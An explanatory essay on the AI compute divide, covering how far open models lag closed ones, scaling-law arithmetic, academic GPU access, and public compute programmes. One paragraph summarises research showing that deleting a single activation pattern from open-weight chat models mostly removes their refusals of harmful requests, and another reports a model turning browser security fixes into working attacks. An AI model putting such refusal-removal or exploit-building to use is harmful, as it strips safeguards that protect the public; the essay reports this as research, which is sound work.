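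Most comparisons also leave out models that closed developers have finished but not released. Cloutier and colleagues noted that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and estimated a delay of about 114 days for Fable. If open developers release their models sooner after training, they are months further behind than the gap between release dates.

Distillation also raises doubts about how independent the followers are. Patel and colleagues thought that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. A developer can catch up cheaply by learning from a stronger model's outputs, but only once that model exists, and its owner may find ways to cut off access. Skill also helps developers keep up. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes that model's strength mainly to the long experience of Z.ai, whose researchers released their first GLM model in 2021.

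A model several months behind can still be worth a lot of money. By August 2026, Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March. Price is one reason customers use open models. In AISI's simulated attack, a full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either of the two Anthropic models in the comparison. Demand for these models is the clearest evidence against the 2023 claim that work outside the GPU-rich group mostly didn't matter commercially.

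### What scarcity costs and teaches

Six weeks before SemiAnalysis published its study of open models, Kan and colleagues wrote that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Kan and Patel worked on both articles. The two views are consistent if compute matters less for following than for leading, and several Chinese researchers have described their position similarly.

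At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He said American developers put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation of models, while his team used most of its own just to meet its delivery commitments. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* gives a translation of his remarks.

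Lin also saw an advantage in having less compute. He thought rich developers wasted GPUs on training runs that turned out to be useless and had little reason to design their algorithms and computing systems together, as poorer ones must. His team had tested ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it couldn't run every experiment on one with 7 billion. It then published the small model so that students with little compute could finish their degrees. But when the moderator asked how likely a Chinese company was to lead the field in three to five years, Lin said 20% and called that very optimistic.

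Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, who was also on the programme, warned that the gap might be widening, because open releases made Chinese developers feel good while most American models stayed closed. Another speaker, Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who used to work at OpenAI, thought the chances of a Chinese lead were quite high. He said Chinese teams could reproduce almost anything within months once someone had proved it possible, but preferred safe problems to ideas that might fail, which, if true, means more chips alone would not put them in the lead.

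### Diminishing returns and the leader's advantage

Two theoretical papers ask what should happen in the long run. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will come close to the leaders because each increase in compute helps less than the one before. They start from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs:

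L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and C is the training compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute removes. Putting in compute budgets that are ten times apart gives the following:

| Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.116 | – |
| 10²³ | 1.991 | 0.125 |
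| 10²⁴ | 1.904 | 0.087 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.800 | 0.043 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.770 | 0.030 |

Suppose one developer always has ten times as much compute as another. When they have 10²³ and 10²² FLOP, their models' losses differ by 0.125. When both have 10,000 times more, the difference is 0.030.

Gundlach and colleagues model a leader whose spending advantage grows. In their model, better chips and algorithms multiply the effective compute a dollar buys by about 3.9 a year for everyone. The leader also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, while the small developer's budget stays at $1,000. The difference in loss between their models grows for a little over three years, peaks at about 0.20 and then shrinks. After ten years it is down to about 0.09, even though the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much. With an older scaling law, in which returns diminish more slowly, the difference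 peaks after about a decade.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. They separate two effects of falling costs. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each developer reach higher performance on the same budget.

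The table above can illustrate both. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP gets a loss of 1.843, which used to take 10²⁵ FLOP, but a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP now gets 1.800 and stays ahead. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will keep discovering new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that others will gain them later.

Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes constant budgets and equal access to new methods. They then relax both assumptions, and each change helps the leaders, who raise their spending faster and keep some discoveries secret. But developers can also publish their models, which gives people capabilities they could never afford to train themselves. Gundlach and colleagues assume that everyone shares algorithmic progress and trains on the same kind of data. They acknowledge that their model may not apply to reinforcement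 learning, where an AI system can learn things that are not in human text. They found that models that were cheap to run were catching up quickly, but the data on models that were cheap to train were inconclusive.

The papers disagree most about how much a small difference in loss matters. Pilz and colleagues accept that the leaders' advantage will shrink where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, or where returns diminish fast enough. But they argue that in financial trading or a lawsuit, being slightly better than an opponent can decide the outcome. Gundlach and colleagues concede that competitive settings may be an exception, but still expect performance to converge in most areas.

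*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson co-wrote, shows that the earlier conclusion depends on how performance is measured. It proves that if a measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, the gap between developers eventually closes even when their compute grows at different exponential rates. If the measure has no limit, the gap usually closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute, and log log C itself grows extremely slowly.

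The length of task that a model can complete has no such limit. Suppose a single mistake ruins a task of many steps. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and a model with half that error rate has the same chance of finishing one of 138. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If both error rates later fall tenfold, the difference in accuracy per step shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05 percentage points, but the two models can then manage 693 and 1,386 steps, so the difference in task length grows tenfold. AISI also found a longer lag on the 32-step attack than on short tasks, although it tested far fewer long attacks and considers that evidence weaker.

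For other purposes a model only has to be good enough, and being several months behind mainly means reaching that level later. GLM-5.3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking, but Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

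## University research and publicly funded compute

Patel and Nishball wrote about startups, open-source researchers and government-backed supercomputers, but did not mention universities. Others extended the label "GPU-poor" to academics, most of whom have far fewer GPUs than the companies the post called poor. In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed had already described a "compute divide" between large technology firms and all but the elite universities.

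Ahmed and Wahed studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to see how publishing changed after 2012, when a neural network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest and researchers unexpectedly took up the method. They used conferences in other parts of computer science, which the change had barely affected, to estimate how many AI papers firms and universities would otherwise have published. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than estimated, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer.

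The divide therefore existed within academia as well as between academia and industry. The study provides weaker evidence about the cause, because Ahmed and Wahed inferred the role of compute from the wording of papers. They also acknowledged that firms had private data and had hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

### What academics have

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and classed a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic labs made about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams were making 81% of them. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none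 from academia.

The best-known figures on academic hardware come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). In April 2024 they surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, recruited through social media, group chats and word of mouth, so the results are only a rough guide. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

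Two-thirds of the respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites a 2023 study by Musser and colleagues in which most academics did not feel compute was their main constraint. Both findings could be right if researchers choose questions that suit their hardware. In that case, asking whether they feel constrained would understate how much scarcity affects their work.

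Khandelwal and colleagues also tested what researchers can pre-train on academic hardware. One example was Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, which its developers had trained on 64 GPUs in three days. With ordinary settings, training it on four A100s would take 41 days. The team tried combinations of methods that save time or memory. One method, sharding, divides a model's working data among the GPUs so that none needs a full copy. Moving the data around takes time, but the freed memory lets each GPU process more text at once, which can save more time than the transfers take. The best combination cut the training time to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, compared with 192 GPU-days for the original training.

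The team estimated these figures by timing a few training steps and multiplying by the number of steps in a full run. The estimates leave out the wait for a shared machine, which one respondent put at up to two or three days. Even at top speed, four A100s could do only about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP in 18 days, and training DeepSeek's V3 took about 1,700 times as much. Academics with this hardware can run careful experiments on small models but cannot train a frontier model.

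Allen and Taufer still relied on the 2024 survey in November 2026. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, offer somewhat newer evidence from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language processing. For each paper that gave enough detail, they calculated the top speed of the largest set of GPUs it reported. The median rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, about the speed of four A100s. That is a 14-fold increase in five years, while OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two. Some of the papers came from industry, so the typical academic probably had less than the median.

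### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

Calling universities irrelevant at the frontier could mean that they cannot train the best models, that they cannot influence the companies that do, or that they cannot check those companies' work. The figures above leave little doubt that universities cannot train the best models, but the other two claims need separate evidence.

FlashAttention is a good example of influential university research. Attention, which relates tokens to one another, produces a table of scores with a row and a column for every token. A text of 8,000 tokens produces 64 million scores. Programs used to write the whole table to the GPU's main memory and read it back, which often took longer than the arithmetic. In 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo published FlashAttention, which splits the table into blocks small enough to stay in the fast memory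 next to the processor.

The model must turn each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. FlashAttention does this one block at a time by keeping a running total, so it doesn't need the whole row at once. Suppose the first block of a row adds up to 6, and one token in it contributes 3. Its weight is 3/6, or 0.5. If the next block adds 2, the total becomes 8, and the program multiplies its earlier results by 6/8. The token's weight is then 0.375, the same as if the program had processed the whole row at once.

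Dao and colleagues timed their training runs on a machine with eight A100s, hardware that some academics have. PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use to build models, added FlashAttention in 2023. DeepSeek said that later versions helped inspire the code for its own form of attention. Even the richest developers benefit from this research, because a method that speeds up training on eight GPUs can save a lot of money on 100,000.

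FlashAttention is an exceptional success, so it is weak evidence of how often academic work has this kind of influence. Chen and colleagues compared GPU power with citations and awards across a broader set of papers. Each year from 2020 to 2023, the top 20% of papers by GPU power accounted for 84–90% of all reported GPU power, but only 27–32% of citations and 20–33% of awards. After adjusting for factors such as topic and year, they found that a paper with ten times the GPU power ranked only about 3.5 percentage points higher in citations.

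This shows that researchers with little hardware can still write papers that other researchers value, but it doesn't show that their work changes what companies do. Chen and colleagues were also mostly comparing small groups of GPUs with slightly larger ones, since only 12% of the 2025 papers that gave a number of GPUs used nine or more.

Testing a finished model often takes little compute, because the tester does not have to train it. In 2023 Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, released SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to write a fix for each problem, and the project's own tests show whether it works. OpenAI and Anthropic later used versions of the benchmark to measure their own progress and published their models' scores.

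Open-weight models also let researchers study a model's internal workings. Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it read harmful and harmless requests. Subtracting one average from the other gave a single pattern, and when they removed it from the model's activity, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. The largest of these models needs about 144 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter and fits on two A100s, so an ordinary university lab could have found this important weakness in safety training.

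Nobody outside the companies can run that experiment on a closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, adds that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they release, and that outsiders often lack the resources to study training methods as well as company researchers can.

Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of how a shortage of compute can hold back research. After OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in 2021, researchers credited much of its success to its training objective. In 2023, researchers at Google, which had plenty of compute, published controlled experiments showing that the objective mattered less than had been thought.

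Besiroglu and colleagues argue that industry's dominance will reduce outside scrutiny. They measured how often teams release code, but not how many flaws go unnoticed when scrutiny falls. Among 94 papers presenting new models at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, 81% of those from purely academic teams came with code. Their statistical model predicts about 49% for purely industrial teams.

The evidence therefore supports "irrelevant" only in the sense that universities cannot train the best models. Academics can still influence the companies that do, check how released models behave, and examine open-weight models closely. But they are poorly placed to check how companies train models or what unreleased models can do.

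### What governments have promised

Ahmed and Wahed suggested that governments might have to pay for a national research cloud. The United States has since moved towards one with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computers belonging to federal agencies, universities and companies. Its pilot began in January 2024 and supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer.

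NAIRR is now becoming permanent. UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* (September 2026) describes a $35 million award over five years for a centre that will coordinate the providers, train users and run a website for them. The award pays for organisation rather than a large new stock of chips. A month earlier, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $100 million for state and regional computing hubs. In 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years.

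California's plan is at an earlier stage. A 2025 state law, SB 53, provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and to submit a proposal by 1 January 2027. The law made this planning depend on money from a later budget.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four "AI gigafactories". Each would be a data centre with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, shared by companies and researchers. In April the Commission raised the number to as many as five, and by summer it had received 76 expressions of interest in building one.

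The table compares these plans with the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. It assumes that the American programmes spend every dollar on H100s at $25,000 each, a typical price in late 2024, and that each gigafactory chip does the work of 2.5 H100s. Both assumptions are generous, since the American programmes must also pay for buildings, electricity and staff.

| Plan | Promised or proposed | H100e at most | Share of OpenAI's compute |
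|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's regional hubs | $100 million | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| NAIRR as the task force proposed it | $2.6 billion | 104,000 | 6% |
| One European gigafactory | 100,000 chips | 250,000 | 14% |
| Five European gigafactories | 500,000 chips | 1,250,000 | 72% |

Only the full European plan comes close, and OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled in 2025. NSF's $100 million would have covered about one day of Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026, which Epoch AI put at almost $10 billion.

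### Arguments over public compute

Most supporters of public compute in the research literature have aims other than building a frontier model, which critics can fairly say such sums will never produce. Besiroglu and colleagues want public compute used for work that companies are likely to neglect, such as interpretability, safety, risky new ideas, and models for neglected diseases or languages with few speakers. Even the smallest plan in the table would be useful for these purposes. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that eight H100s could train a 6.9-billion-parameter model in 32 days. At that rate, 4,000 H100s could train more than 5,000 such models a year.

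A second complaint is that public money ends up with the companies whose dominance it is meant to reduce. Patel and Nishball wrote in 2023 that everyone from Meta to startups was passing capital to Nvidia, and a government buying GPUs would do the same. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends open standards, software that users can move between providers, and contracts that protect their data and models. These measures would make it easier to leave a cloud company, and owning hardware would avoid the cost of renting it, but neither would do much to reduce dependence on Nvidia.

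It might also be better to give researchers models instead of chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that open-weight models let people without GPUs partly avoid the hardware barrier, because someone else has already paid for the training and the smaller versions run on ordinary servers. The paper also cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of using a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. *After the Award* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic programmes that give researchers access to closed models, along with grants of Google Cloud credit.

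But running a free model still requires hardware. V3 needs about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, more than twice the 320 gigabytes on four of the larger A100s. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* therefore treats public compute for running and adapting models as a condition for open AI to deliver its promised benefits. Donated access has a different weakness because the company under study decides who gets it and what they can see.

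Besiroglu and colleagues stress the value of independence. They cite a well-known 2021 critique of large language models, after which one of its authors at Google reportedly lost their job. But they are open to cooperation with companies, and propose common rules for giving outside researchers deeper access to closed models, with independent auditors to check what academics cannot. More chips would not provide that access, so these proposals complement public compute.

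The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio's team, concluded that attempts to close the divide in AI research "have not been successful" and that the efforts then under way, including wider access to compute and open models, would need a lot of time and money. This discussion mainly concerned poorer countries, where it was unclear whether new computers would attract skilled people or go unused for lack of them. The 2026 edition covers fewer subjects and has no section on this divide, but it says that recent open models and early experiments in spreading training across many sites may widen scientists' access.

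In the United States, the concentration of use at the strongest universities has been a bigger problem than idle public computers. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and took up roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Applying for computing time and money takes staff that smaller institutions often lack. Allen and Taufer want the new operations centre, which is still working out how the permanent NAIRR will run, to decide now how researchers at smaller institutions will get access.
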